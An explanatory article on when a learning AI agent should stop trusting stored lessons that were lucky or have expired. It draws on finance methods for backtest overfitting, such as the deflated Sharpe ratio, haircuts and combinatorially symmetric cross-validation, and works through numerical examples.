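# When a learning agent should stop trusting lessons from a past environment

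## How agents learn lessons from outcomes, and two ways a lesson can mislead

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal by taking actions and reading the results. It may run code, query a database, call a web service or place an order. Many agents also save something from each attempt to use in later ones. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that uses experience and feedback to update its own reusable parts. Under this definition, a saved record counts only if the agent later uses it. A lesson here is anything an agent stores from past results and uses to guide later actions, such as a rule, a note, a skill or an edit to its own instructions.

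A lesson can mislead an agent because it was never true and its record looks good only by chance (a lucky lesson), or because it was true when the agent learned it but the environment has since changed (an expired lesson). The environment is whatever determines the results of the agent's actions, such as a market, a tool, a database or a stream of tasks. Investors who pick trading rules from historical prices face the same two problems, which researchers in quantitative finance have studied for decades as backtest overfitting and structural breaks. Like the agent, an investor has a rule and a record of its results, and has to decide when to stop acting on the rule.

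### The learning loop

In outline, the agent acts, observes the result, and proposes a lesson, which it scores and stores. When a suitable task comes up, it retrieves the lesson and acts on it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes one implementation, in which an agent works on a single task over many scored rounds. The agent starts each round by choosing whether to develop a new approach, refine the current solution, or debug it if it failed. A skill picker then pulls reusable skills from the task's library. The model writes its next solution with access to those skills, some standing rules, and an account of earlier attempts. An evaluator runs the solution and returns feedback. Finally, a skill writer records lessons from the round, adding several new skills or none.

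The evaluator in this loop scores only the solution, so if a round drew on three skills and went well, all three get credit, including any that made no difference. Other designs test the lesson itself before they store it. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three learning methods. One of them, Meta-Harness, proposes edits to the agent's own files and accepts an edit only if accuracy improves on a set of validation tasks. Another, ReasoningBank, distils finished episodes into memory items and retrieves the most similar item when a new task arrives. Testing lessons before storing them should keep out some bad ones, but not all, because when an agent tests many candidates on the same few tasks, some will pass by luck.

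### Where lessons are kept

Training can write a lesson into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model responds. Agents can also keep lessons outside the weights, in what Chen and colleagues call the harness: the system prompt, the accumulated memory, the skill libraries and the control code that ties them together. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* gives several examples. ExpeL extracts written insights from past attempts, Voyager builds a collection of executable skills, Agent Workflow Memory turns records of past tasks into reusable routines, and Gödel Agent rewrites its own program.

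Many current agents learn only in this outer layer and leave the weights frozen. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examines four such systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, which all adapt by accumulating and reusing stored experience. The reasons are practical. Chen and colleagues point out that retraining a large model after every session is far too expensive, and that fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode the model's general abilities. Editing a text file costs little and takes effect at once. Commercial products work this way too. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that each session begins with an empty context, and that knowledge carries over through instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes from a user's corrections and preferences. The agent treats both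 as context, so they influence its behaviour, but it may depart from them.

Some methods do write to the weights. SEAL generates its own edits for parameter updates. *ENGRAM* (2026) starts with an external store and moves verified experience from there into the weights, which requires deciding when a stored experience should enter training and when the external record can be deleted. A lesson in the weights is harder to undo later because it has no separate entry to delete, whereas a person or an agent can read, date and delete a note.

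### One rule out of forty

Suppose an agent answers questions from a company's sales staff by writing queries to the company's database. Without any rule for writing queries, it gets about half of them right. It tries 40 rules, each on 20 tasks, and keeps the one with the best record, which is to take a customer's country from the billing table and ignore the profile table. With that rule, it succeeded on 14 of the 20 tasks. The agent writes the rule into its notes and applies it from then on.

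This record has several possible explanations. The billing table may really be more accurate than the other table, in which case the rule is good. The tables may instead be equally accurate, and the rule may have been tested on an easy batch of questions. With 40 rules being tried, one can easily reach 14 by chance, and the lesson is then lucky. Or the billing table may have been the better source in March, when the agent ran its trials, but in June the company moved billing to a new system and stopped updating the old table. In that case the lesson has expired. This is a silent change, because the queries still run and return a country, and no message, error or version number reveals that anything changed.

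The agent's notes record 14 out of 20 in every case, so neither the agent nor an engineer reading them can tell from that number which history is true. To find out, they would need results on other tasks or from other dates, a count of the rules that competed, or a look at the table.

### Selection sets, held-out data and backtests

The tasks used to compare the 40 rules and choose one are called the selection set. Held-out data are data that played no part in the choice, such as another 20 questions that the agent set aside beforehand. People in finance call these in-sample and out-of-sample data. Because the agent chose its rule based on the rule's record on the selection set, that record is not an independent check on the rule.

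Investors mostly build such records by backtest. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines a backtest as a historical simulation of an investment strategy, which uses old prices to calculate the profits and losses the strategy would have made. The paper's example is a popular rule based on moving averages, in which an investor owns a stock whenever its average price over a short recent window is above its average over a longer one. The rule doesn't specify the length of either window, so a researcher can try 5 days against 50, then 10 against 200, and so on through every pair, and keep the most profitable one. Each pair is a trial, meaning a candidate that someone scored, whether or not they report it. The search is easy, and the winning pair's profits may come from quirks of that one stretch of prices.

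Backtests are usually scored by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as a government note pays) divided by the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they swing. It is usually stated per year. Suppose two funds both beat the safe rate by an average of 6 percentage points a year, but one has a standard deviation of 12 points and the other 24. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.5 and 0.25, so the steadier fund earned twice as much for each unit of risk. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd defend the measure but find most analyses of it statistically flawed, partly because analysts overlook how short the record is and how many strategies competed. It is just as easy to overlook these things when reading a success rate of 14 out of 20.

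Held-out data protect against error only while they stay unseen. Bailey and colleagues remark that a researcher who had the full price history all along has a credibility problem when claiming to have held part of it back. They praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on prices that did not yet exist. An agent has the same problem as the researcher with the full history if its supposedly fresh tasks already appear in its notes.

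Held-out tasks are also much better at catching lessons that only worked by luck than lessons that will later become outdated. If the agent had tested a billing rule that was correct in March on 20 more questions that month, the rule would most likely have passed, but it would still have started to fail in June.

### Environments that change

A stationary environment is one whose rules and probabilities stay the same. A die has the same odds on its thousandth throw as on its first, so every throw adds evidence about those odds. Similarly, more context about a fixed task usually means more evidence about that task. In a nonstationary environment, the rules or probabilities change over time. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) observes that a past episode may then be useful, obsolete or misleading, or may become useful again when old conditions return.

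*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) uses fraud detection to illustrate sudden, gradual and recurring change. Change is sudden when a new policy takes effect and a wave of new tactics defeats the detection model overnight. It is gradual when fraudsters adapt over months and the model loses accuracy with no obvious sign. It is recurring when fraud jumps around Black Friday every year and falls back afterwards. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of slow change. In one, the new pattern becomes more common beside the old, as when a company moves its billing records to a new system region by region. In the other, called incremental, the old pattern turns into the new one through intermediate stages, with no clear boundary between them. Economists use the term structural break for a lasting change, at some date, in the process that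 generates the data, and the company's June switch would be an example.

The tasks can change while the tools stay the same. Chen and colleagues built a stream of this kind from two groups of 50 training tasks that use the same software tools. Users in the first group leave out details that the agent needs, so it should ask for them. Users in the second group supply everything, and the scoring penalises unnecessary questions. The lesson "ask before you act" is therefore correct for the first 50 tasks and harmful for the next 50, and nobody tells the agent when the change happens. Announcing the change would alter what is being tested because, as Run and Ding note, success after a clearly signalled change mostly shows that an agent can read and follow the signal.

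Run and Ding also offer a workable standard for judging a stored item. The item is valid at a given moment if using it improves the agent's decisions, or at least doesn't make them worse, compared with ignoring it. An item's age doesn't determine whether it is valid. A recent and very successful episode becomes misleading as soon as the goal changes, and an agent can go wrong by copying tool calls from its notes after the tool's interface has changed. An old lesson about Black Friday becomes valid again every November. It therefore matters whether a failing lesson has expired or only ever seemed true by luck, because only an expired lesson may become true again.

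### What finance offers, and where the comparison is weak

Both errors are severe in investing. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020) estimate in *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?* that someone who trades currencies, government bonds or commodity futures on monthly returns has a few hundred observations per asset. Those observations are noisy. An average single stock returns perhaps 5 percent a year more than cash, with a volatility of nearly 40 percent, about eight times the return the investor hopes to measure. Computers also let investment managers search thousands or even millions of candidate strategies, as Bailey and colleagues describe, so some can easily look good by luck.

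Markets also change, partly because people learn from them. When traders find a reliable signal and buy on it, they push up the price until the signal stops working, so a true trading rule can expire because somebody discovered it. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) make the related point in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* that prices reflect the actions of people, who may be influenced by other people's actions and by past research. Few of an agent's tools change because someone learned from them. A billing table does not become outdated because an agent found it useful, though fraudsters do adapt to the methods that catch them.

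The comparison is weakest when it comes to getting new evidence. Israel and colleagues write that the only way to get more data for return prediction is to wait, whereas engineers can send a self-driving car out for another 100,000 miles. An investor cannot rerun 2008 to see whether the same rule would lose money again. An agent that works with software is often in a situation more like the engineers'. It can check when the billing table was last updated, read a tool's documentation, repeat a question, or try the rule on 20 new questions tomorrow.

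Running the same 20 tasks again shows how much the agent's answers vary between attempts, but only new tasks can show whether those 20 were unusually easy. Some agents, such as one that sets prices or one that writes to customers whose replies take weeks, are in nearly as bad a position as the investor. The statistical methods of finance suit these agents best, because they are meant for people who have little besides the record of past results. An agent that can inspect its environment directly should do that before using these methods.

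### The price of each mistake

An investor choosing a fund manager can hire one who has no skill or pass over one who does. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, treat these mistakes as Type I errors (false positives) and Type II errors (false negatives). The cost of each error depends on the decision. An investor might want to treat a bad hire as five times as costly as a missed good one, but Harvey and Liu object that the usual methods can't account for this preference because they control the rate of false positives and often ignore false negatives. The size of each error also matters, since one unskilled manager may lag the market slightly while another loses heavily.

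Large institutions have hired and dismissed investment managers based partly on past performance, with little benefit. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) studied decisions made between 1994 and 2003 by 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations behind pension funds and similar plans. The sponsors hired managers who had earned large positive excess returns, but those returns did not continue after the hiring. They dismissed managers for various reasons, including poor performance. Where Goyal and Wahal could compare a dismissed manager with the replacement, the sponsors would have earned about the same if they had kept the original manager.

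An agent can make the corresponding mistakes of continuing to trust a bad lesson and dropping a good one. Suppose the billing rule really lifts success from 50 to 70 percent. If the agent drops it, it gets 20 fewer correct answers in every hundred and has to search again for a good rule, with another chance of being misled by luck. If the rule only looked good by luck and the two tables are equally accurate, keeping it does little direct harm, although it takes up space in the prompt and may stop the agent from looking for something better. An expired rule can be much worse than none, because it sends the agent to a table that is now wrong, and any new lessons the agent draws while following it may be wrong too. The stakes of the task also matter. Staff can correct a wrong country in a sales report, but perhaps not a deleted customer record, so the same 14 out of 20 could justify using a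 rule at once in one job and checking it first in another.

Of the two mistakes, keeping a bad lesson is easier to detect than deleting a good one, because a bad lesson in use keeps producing failures that someone can count. A deleted lesson produces no results, so the agent may never learn that it was good. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) holds that agents must evaluate their skills, update them when environments change and remove obsolete or conflicting ones. Removal is the risky step. An agent that instead sets a doubtful lesson aside and retries it occasionally has more upkeep to do, but it can still find out that the doubt was a mistake.

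## How much luck selection adds to the best result

The 14 out of 20 in the agent's notes is the best of 40 scores, and the best of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the candidate is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The size of the effect depends mainly on the number of candidates and the length of each one's record, so anyone who knows both can estimate how good a result luck alone would have produced.

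### Forty worthless rules

Suppose none of the 40 rules makes any difference, and the agent has an even chance of success on each task, independent of the other tasks. A run of 20 tasks then has 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely outcomes. The number of outcomes with exactly k successes is the binomial coefficient C(20, k), which is 38,760 for 14 successes, 15,504 for 15, and 4,845, 1,140, 190, 20 and 1 for 16 through 20. These add up to 60,460, so the chance of 14 or more successes with any one rule is 60,460 / 1,048,576, or 5.8 percent.

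A single worthless rule has about a 6 percent chance of scoring 14 or more, so that result would be mildly surprising if only one rule were tested. With 40 worthless rules whose scores are independent, the chance that every rule falls short of 14 is 0.9423^40, or about 9 percent, so at least one reaches 14 about 91 percent of the time.

The best of 40 worthless rules should score 14.7 out of 20 on average, so the agent's winning score of 14 is slightly worse than luck alone should produce. This average is the sum, for every k from 1 to 20, of the probability that the best rule scores at least k. That probability is practically 100 percent for scores up to 12, 99.6 percent for 13, 91 percent for 14, 57 percent for 15, 21 percent for 16, 5 percent for 17 and just under 1 percent for 18. On 20 new tasks, a worthless winner would average 10.

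Twenty tasks per rule are too few to reliably pick one good rule out of 40. Requiring a score of at least 17 would limit false positives, since the best of 40 worthless rules scores that high about as rarely as one worthless rule tested alone scores at least 14. But a rule that truly lifts success to 70 percent reaches 17 only 11 percent of the time, so this threshold would reject nearly nine in ten such rules. Taking the top scorer doesn't solve the problem either. If one rule truly succeeds 70 percent of the time and the other 39 are worthless, the good rule finishes alone in first place in 31 percent of searches, and at least one worthless rule beats it in 53 percent.

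### The expected best of N chance results

Most scores are not simple counts of successes, so a general formula is useful. Suppose N independent scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We write z(p) for the value that a score falls below with probability p. For example, z(0.99) is 2.33.

Call a the level z(1 − 1/N), which any single score exceeds with probability 1/N. On average one of the N scores lands above a. How far above depends on how quickly the bell curve thins out there. Let b be the distance from a up to z(1 − 1/(Ne)), the level that a single score exceeds with probability 1/(Ne), where e is about 2.718. Around a, the tail of the curve shrinks almost exponentially, by a factor of e for each further step of length b, so a score exceeds a + xb with probability of about e^(−x)/N. All N scores then stay below a + xb with probability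 (1 − e^(−x)/N)^N, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as N grows. That limit is the Gumbel distribution, and its mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant g, about 0.577. The expected best score is therefore a + gb, or, written out:

K(N) = (1 − g) · z(1 − 1/N) + g · z(1 − 1/(Ne))

For 100 trials the two levels are 2.33 and 2.68, which gives K = 2.53. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post that implements these methods in code, checks the formula by drawing 10,000 sets of 100 random scores. The best score in a set averaged 2.50. The formula also works reasonably well for the agent's rules. A worthless rule succeeds on an average of 10 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.24. Since K(40) is 2.19, the expected best is 10 + 2.19 × 2.24, or 14.9, compared with 14.7 from the exact calculation.

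K grows slowly with the number of trials. It is already 1.57 at ten trials, and going from 100 trials to 1,000 adds only about 0.7. A researcher who picks the best of ten versions therefore gets about half as much luck as one who picks the best of a thousand, even if trying ten feels like hardly searching.

### How long a backtest must be

Applying K to trading strategies requires the size of the chance error in an estimated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and colleagues take from Andrew Lo's 2002 work. If returns are independent and normal, the variance of an estimated annual Sharpe ratio is (1 + SR²/2q) / y, where SR is the true ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. For a worthless strategy, SR is zero and q drops out, leaving a standard error of 1/√y. More years of data therefore help to expose a worthless strategy, but recording returns daily instead of monthly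 doesn't.

Over five years the standard error is 0.45, so the best of 100 worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 × 0.45, or about 1.1, although its true ratio is zero.

The expected best result of N worthless strategies over y years is K(N)/√y. To keep this at or below a target S, an investor needs a minimum backtest length of (K(N)/S)² years. Bailey and colleagues also give an upper bound on this minimum, which is always below 2 ln(N)/S² and can be calculated without a table of normal quantiles.

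| Independent worthless trials | K(N) | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years needed to hold the expected best to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

A well-known warning comes from the second row. Bailey and colleagues wrote that with five years of data, nobody should try more than 45 independent configurations, or they are "almost guaranteed" to find a strategy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1 and a true ratio of zero. The arithmetic behind 45 is right, but "almost guaranteed" is too strong, because an expected best of 1.0 doesn't mean that the best will almost always reach 1.0. A worthless strategy has a 1.27 percent chance of reaching 1.0 over five years, so the chance that at least one of 45 does is 44 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 235 trials.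 In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (2016), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues softened the claim to "likely", which is still slightly too strong.

The minimum backtest length is a poor safety standard because, at that length, luck alone produces the target result nearly half the time. An investor who has tried 45 strategies needs a little over nine years of data to have only a 5 percent chance of seeing a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 by luck.

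The 2016 paper also describes a public demonstration tool that searches for the best seasonal trading rule on random, unpredictable prices. It tries every combination of entry day within the month, holding period, stop-loss level, and whether to bet on rising or falling prices. In the paper's example, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used for the search and −0.18 on later ones. The example's settings give about 20,000 combinations and about four and a half years of daily prices. If the combinations were independent, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9. But many of them are nearly the same rule, since holding a stock for 15 days instead of 14 makes little difference, so the effective number of trials is smaller than the number of combinations.

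The agent can use the same reasoning to choose how many tasks to test each rule on. A worthless rule's success rate over n tasks has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so the luckiest of 40 such rules should score about 0.5 + 1.09/√n. That is 74 percent with 20 tasks per rule, 70 percent with 30, and 60 percent with 120. With 120 tasks each, a rule that truly succeeds 70 percent of the time would almost always beat the luckiest worthless one. The whole search would then take 4,800 runs, which a software agent may be able to finish in an afternoon.

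### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

The simple standard error assumes normal returns, but many strategies don't have them. Someone who sells insurance against market crashes earns a small, steady income in most months and occasionally loses a great deal. If the record contains few crashes, the average looks high and the standard deviation looks low. Statisticians describe such returns by their skewness, which is negative when large losses are more extreme than large gains, and their kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns of either kind occur. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3.

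Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, built both numbers into a measure called the probabilistic Sharpe ratio:

PSR = Φ( (SR − SR*) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²) )

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio, SR* is the benchmark it has to beat, T is the number of returns, s is their skewness, k is their kurtosis, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. SR and SR* must use the same time interval as the returns, so daily returns need daily ratios. When SR is positive and above SR*, a longer record increases √(T − 1) and raises the confidence that the strategy beats the benchmark, while negative skewness and high kurtosis enlarge the denominator and reduce that confidence.

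The blog post's worked example is a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, about five years. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. Dividing 2.5 by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a daily ratio of 0.1575. The expression under the root in the denominator is 1 + 0.472 + 0.056, or 1.528, and its square root is 1.236. The observed ratio is therefore 0.1575 × 35.34 / 1.236 = 4.5 standard errors above a benchmark of zero. A strategy with no skill would do this well about three times in a million, so luck would be a very poor explanation if this were the only strategy anyone had tried.

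### The deflated Sharpe ratio

But the strategy in the example was the best of 100. For such cases, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, replace the benchmark of zero with the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies, which is K(N) times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. The rest of the formula stays the same. They designed the measure to correct for both selection among many trials and non-normal returns, and people usually describe the result as the probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero.

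The annual Sharpe ratios of the 100 trials had a variance of 0.5, so their standard deviation was 0.707. The benchmark is 0.707 × 2.53 = 1.79 a year, or 0.1127 a day. The strategy beats it by 0.0448 a day, which is 0.0448 × 35.34 / 1.236 = 1.28 standard errors. The deflated Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.90. Many researchers want at least 0.95 to call a finding significant, so the strategy narrowly fails when we account for the other 99 trials, although it seemed beyond doubt on its own.

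The result depends on the number of trials, the distribution of returns, and the spread of Sharpe ratios across trials. It would be 0.99 with 10 trials, 0.64 with 1,000, and 0.94 if the returns had been normal. Over five years, chance alone gives the Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies a variance of about 0.2. The example's variance of 0.5 is much larger, so the 100 strategies probably differed in true quality too, or their returns broke the assumptions in some other way. With a variance of 0.2, the result would be 0.99.

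### Correlated returns and weak tests

*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) extends these formulas to returns that are both non-normal and serially correlated (one month's return helps predict the next). Funds that hold rarely traded assets often have serially correlated returns because their estimates of the assets' value adjust slowly. Positively correlated months share some information, so 24 of them provide less evidence than 24 independent months.

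skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a published skill file for coding agents, reproduces in code the authors' example of applying their formulas to a hedge fund with a 24-month record. The fund's monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.456, and the correlation between one month and the next is 0.2. The p-value, which is the probability of a record at least this good if the fund has no skill, would be 1.3 percent if the months were independent. The correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratio by (1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 1.5, which raises the p-value to 3.4 percent.

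A p-value of 3.4 percent passes the usual 5 percent test. But passing means less when the test has a low probability of detecting a strategy that works, known as low power. With this record length and these returns, the test detects a skilled fund with a true monthly ratio of 0.5 only 59 percent of the time, compared with the 78 percent calculated under the usual assumption of independent normal returns. Investors who require two good years will therefore turn away about four in ten such funds.

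### A p-value is not the chance of a false finding

The p-value of 3.4 percent is calculated on the assumption that the fund has no skill. The probability that the fund has no skill also depends on how common skilled funds are, so the p-value alone can't give it. López de Prado and colleagues list treating the p-value as that probability among the most common mistakes in the field.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 funds are skilled. About 31 of the 900 unskilled funds, or 3.4 percent, will have a record at least as good as this one, and so will about 54 of the skilled funds. That means 31 of the 85 funds with such a record, or 36 percent, have no skill, so the chance of a false finding is about ten times the p-value.

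The same applies to the deflated Sharpe ratio. The blog post concludes from its value of 0.90 that the strategy has a 10 percent chance of making no money. The calculation doesn't support this, because it includes no estimate of how many strategies work. It measures how far the strategy's record lies above the best result expected from a group of worthless strategies. An investor who knew that only one strategy in a hundred makes money should put the chance that this one makes none much higher than 10 percent.

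Suppose one candidate rule in ten is good and succeeds 70 percent of the time, while the others are worthless and succeed 50 percent of the time. Among 1,000 rules, about 19 good ones and 33 worthless ones will score exactly 14 out of 20. A rule with that score, like the billing rule, therefore has a 37 percent chance of being good. This chance is the same whether the agent tried 40 rules or 400, as long as one in ten is good. In practice, a longer search often includes a larger share of bad rules, which lowers the chance.

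The agent doesn't know this share and can't work it out by looking at its winners. In *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) prove that in-sample statistics alone cannot determine what fraction of findings is false when the findings come from search and selection. Recent studies had tried to estimate that fraction from published financial research and concluded that most of the discoveries were genuine. An agent would do better to test some of its past winners on new tasks and count how many still work.

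### When volatility comes in clusters

Market returns also tend to alternate between calm and turbulent periods. In GARCH(1,1), a common model of this, today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and the square of yesterday's return, so a large move in either direction makes another large move more likely. Returns can then look uncorrelated from day to day even though the size of the swings is quite predictable.

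In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratio for returns of this kind, based on how persistent the volatility is and how heavy the tails are. They also show that the usual theory, in which the estimate has a normal distribution and its error halves when the record becomes four times as long, holds only for some return processes. According to KUST Review, Khalifa University's science magazine, the usual approach needs a correction when tails are light and can fail completely when extreme events are so common that some of the averages in the formulas don't exist. Kurtosis is one such average. You can compute it for any finite record, but if the true value is infinite, the result keeps jumping whenever a new extreme arrives.

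*Estimation errors of the Sharpe ratio for long-memory stochastic volatility models* (2006) found a similar failure in a different model, where a turbulent period affects volatility for a very long time afterwards. The error there shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the number of observations. Extending the record from five years to twenty would then cut the error by less than half, and the backtest lengths in the table above would be too short.

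An agent's tasks can be clustered too. If 15 of the 20 test questions come from one customer account with tidy records, they succeed or fail together, so the binomial calculation greatly understates how much the score can vary.

### Haircuts

Investors have long used a cruder remedy, cutting any backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, replace this with a calculation. They multiply the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years to get a t-ratio, and find its p-value, p, as if only one test had been run. Then they adjust p for the number of tests, N. If the tests are independent, the adjusted value is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula that gave 91 percent for the agent's 40 rules. Finally, they convert the adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio and call the reduction from the original a haircut.

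In their example, a strategy with 20 years of monthly returns has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 and a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, less than half the original. They also applied the method to three well-known strategies for US shares. The first buys shares that are cheap relative to earnings, the second (momentum) buys recent winners, and the third (betting against beta) buys shares that move less than the market. Each also sells the opposite kind of share.

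| Strategy | Reported Sharpe ratio | After 10 tests | After 50 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-to-price | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With 50 tests, the weakest strategy loses half its ratio and the strongest, betting against beta, loses 8 percent. The tail of the bell curve thins out so fast that multiplying a tiny p-value by 50 lowers the t-ratio only slightly, in this case from 7.29 to 6.64. Harvey and Liu conclude that the 50 percent rule is too lenient for annual ratios below 0.4 and too harsh for those above 1.0. The small reduction for betting against beta partly reflects its longer record, since its t-ratio implies about 87 years of data, compared with just under 50 for the other two strategies.

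Harvey and Liu compare three ways to adjust p-values when tests are correlated or several findings are being judged. The Bonferroni method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method does the same to the smallest p-value, then uses a smaller multiplier for each successively larger one. Both limit the chance of making even one false discovery. The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli (BHY) method limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. In an example with six p-values between 0.005 and 0.06, one strategy is significant at the 5 percent level under Bonferroni, two under Holm, and four under BHY. Harvey and Liu prefer BHY for investing and would keep the stricter methods for cases like a space mission, where one faulty part can be catastrophic.

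The haircut and the deflated Sharpe ratio can give very different results. For the strategy with a ratio of 2.5 after 100 trials, the haircut for independent tests reduces the ratio to about 2.1, with an adjusted p-value of around three in a million. The deflated Sharpe ratio for the same strategy was 0.90, below the usual standard. The haircut formula assumes that worthless strategies differ only by sampling error, and in this simple form it ignores skewness and kurtosis. The deflated ratio uses the observed spread of the trials, which was much larger than sampling error would produce. If the extra spread comes from real differences in quality, the deflated benchmark is too strict because it treats the whole spread as luck. If it comes from fat tails or correlated returns that the simple formula misses, the haircut is too small. The 100 Sharpe ratios aren't enough to tell which explanation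 is right, but the return series used to calculate them might be.

### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these methods need the number of trials, which is often unknown. Harvey and Liu acknowledge that choosing the number takes judgement, because no one observes the whole history of tests. Academic researchers alone had tried at least 316 factors to explain stock returns, and those trials count to some extent toward the total for anyone who tests a new one. An agent can get a better count by logging every candidate, including those it abandoned after a bad first result. The deflated ratio also needs the spread of the trials' scores, so the log should include those too. Overlapping runs must still be converted into an effective number of trials, and someone who wants a strategy to pass can choose a conversion that lowers the benchmark.

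The calculation also assumes that the process behind the record is stable. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) notes that Mertens and Christie assumed stationarity and ergodicity when they derived the more general error formulas, which don't require normal returns. Ergodicity means that averages over one long enough history approach the true averages. If a market changed halfway through a backtest, the backtest's Sharpe ratio mixes two periods and may not describe either of them.

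A change after the record ends doesn't affect the calculation. If the agent had tried only the billing rule, on 2,000 questions in March, and got 1,400 right, any of these methods would have given the rule nearly the highest possible score, but the rule would still have started to fail in June.

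## Testing whether a selection procedure overfits

The deflated Sharpe ratio and the haircut are both used to evaluate a single selected strategy. An investor can also test the procedure that selected it by checking how strategies chosen the same way perform on data not used to choose them. One selection provides too little evidence, so the investor can repeat the procedure on many parts of the record and test each selected strategy on the rest.

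An ordinary hold-out makes the choice only once, so an unusual stretch of prices can make a good strategy look bad or a bad one look good. It also uses up data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, cite advice against hold-outs with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. Their alternative uses every part of the record for both choosing and testing. They call a selection procedure overfit if the strategies it picks are expected to rank below the median candidate on data not used to pick them, which means an investor would do better to pick at random.

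### Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation

The method, usually shortened to CSCV, has six steps:

1. Build a table with one column for each trial and one row for each date. Each cell holds that trial's profit or loss on that date.
2. Cut the table by date into an even number S of equal blocks.
3. Take half of the blocks as the selection set and the other half as the test set. Do this for every possible choice of half the blocks.
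4. In each split, pick the trial with the best score on the selection set.
5. Rank all N trials on the test set, from 1 for the worst to N for the best, and divide the winner's rank by N + 1. A result below 0.5 means that the winner fell below the median.
6. Count the share of splits in which this happened. That share is the probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO.

A small example has four quarterly blocks and three strategies. The cells are returns in percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, the investor picks the strategy with the highest total return instead of the highest Sharpe ratio.

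| Strategy | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Z | −3 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four.

| Selection blocks | Returns of X, Y, Z | Winner | Test blocks | Returns of X, Y, Z | Winner's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7, 3, −4 | X | C, D | −4, 4, 6 | last |
| A, C | 3, 4, 1 | Y | B, D | 0, 3, 1 | first |
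| A, D | 5, 2, −1 | X | B, C | −2, 5, 3 | last |
| B, C | −2, 5, 3 | Y | A, D | 5, 2, −1 | middle |
| B, D | 0, 3, 1 | Y | A, C | 3, 4, 1 | first |
| C, D | −4, 4, 6 | Z | A, B | 7, 3, −4 | last |

The winner comes last in three of the six splits, so the PBO is 50 percent. (Some versions of the formula also count a winner that lands exactly on the median, which would make it 67 percent. With an even number of trials this can't happen.)

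Using the whole record, the investor would pick Y, which gained in every quarter and may well be a good strategy. The 50 percent figure describes the procedure of picking the strategy with the best return over two quarters, which selected X or Z in half the splits. The figure is also somewhat pessimistic, because the choice in each split uses only half the investor's data.

Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which give 12,870 splits (their text misprints this as 12,780). With four years of daily returns, each block covers three months. *Mitigating Return Drag and Regime Whipsaws in Sector Rotation* (2026) also uses 16 blocks, to test nine settings of one strategy, but has only 65 monthly returns. That leaves about four returns per block, which is very little data for ranking strategies.

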